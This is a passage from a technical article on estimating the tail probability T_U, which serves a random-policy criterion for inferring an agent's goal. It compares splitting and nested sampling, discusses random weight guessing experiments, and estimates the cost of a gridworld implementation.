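|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 102,400 | 100,000 | 0.14 |
| 20 | 105 million | 200,000 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 10^32 | 1 million | 0.46 |
| 535 | 10^163 | 5.4 million | 1.1 |

*Nested sampling* is a similar method that replaces only the worst policy at each step. With 1,000 policies and g = 20, it takes about 14,000 replacements and has an error of about 12 percent.

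These error estimates assume that the random changes can reach all the good policies. Suppose the good policies form two groups, and getting from one to the other by single changes means passing through policies below the current median. All 1,000 samples may then end up in the same group. If the other group contains 99 percent of the policies that do as well as the agent, the estimate of T_U will be 100 times too small and g will be 6.6 bits too high.

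A simplicity prior makes this problem worse, because the samples are then programs, and changing one bit of a program can change everything it does. Splitting also fails for an all-or-nothing contrived utility function, because no policy is partly successful, so nothing guides the samples towards π*. Sampling is unnecessary in that case, since T_U is the baseline probability of acting exactly like π*.

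Inferring a goal means repeating the calculation for every candidate U. With plain sampling, an observer can simulate each random policy once and score the results under all the candidates. Splitting needs a new run for each candidate, because the medians depend on U. If the observer also corrects for Z_U, the stages have to continue past the agent's value to the best policy.

### Measurements of random policies

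Experiments on random weight guessing come closest to measuring T_U. Researchers draw a neural network's weights at random, use the network as a policy without training it, and record its average return. The share of networks that reach a given return is the tail probability of that return, with the task's own reward as U and the random networks as the baseline. Declan Oller and colleagues did this in 2020 for several classic control tasks. They found that small untrained networks often performed well and that a few popular benchmarks were trivial. An agent therefore gets few bits for solving one of those benchmarks.

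This approach can measure only modest scores. With 10,000 networks, the smallest share above zero is one in 10,000, so the highest measurable score is about 13 bits. The result also depends on the network's size and weight distribution, because these define the baseline.

Many IRL papers report how well a random policy does, but that figure can't replace T_U. T_U depends on how often a policy drawn from the baseline does at least as well as the agent, so computing it requires the whole distribution. The random policy that Bajgar and colleagues score as 0, for example, gives only an average return.

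Nobody appears to have published an implementation of the random-policy criterion, even for a small gridworld, but a basic version looks feasible. The 8-by-8 gridworlds of Bajgar and colleagues have 64 states and five actions, so there are about 2^149 deterministic policies and no score can exceed 149 bits. With 1,000 policies per stage and ten changes to each, splitting would evaluate at most about 1.5 million policies for each candidate goal. Evaluating a policy means solving 64 linear equations. If that takes a millisecond, scoring a goal would take at most about 25 minutes, with an error of about half a bit if the samples mix well. This estimate assumes a uniform baseline and a short list of goals with agreed complexities, whereas Kosoy's proposal uses a simplicity prior as the baseline and considers all computable utility functions.
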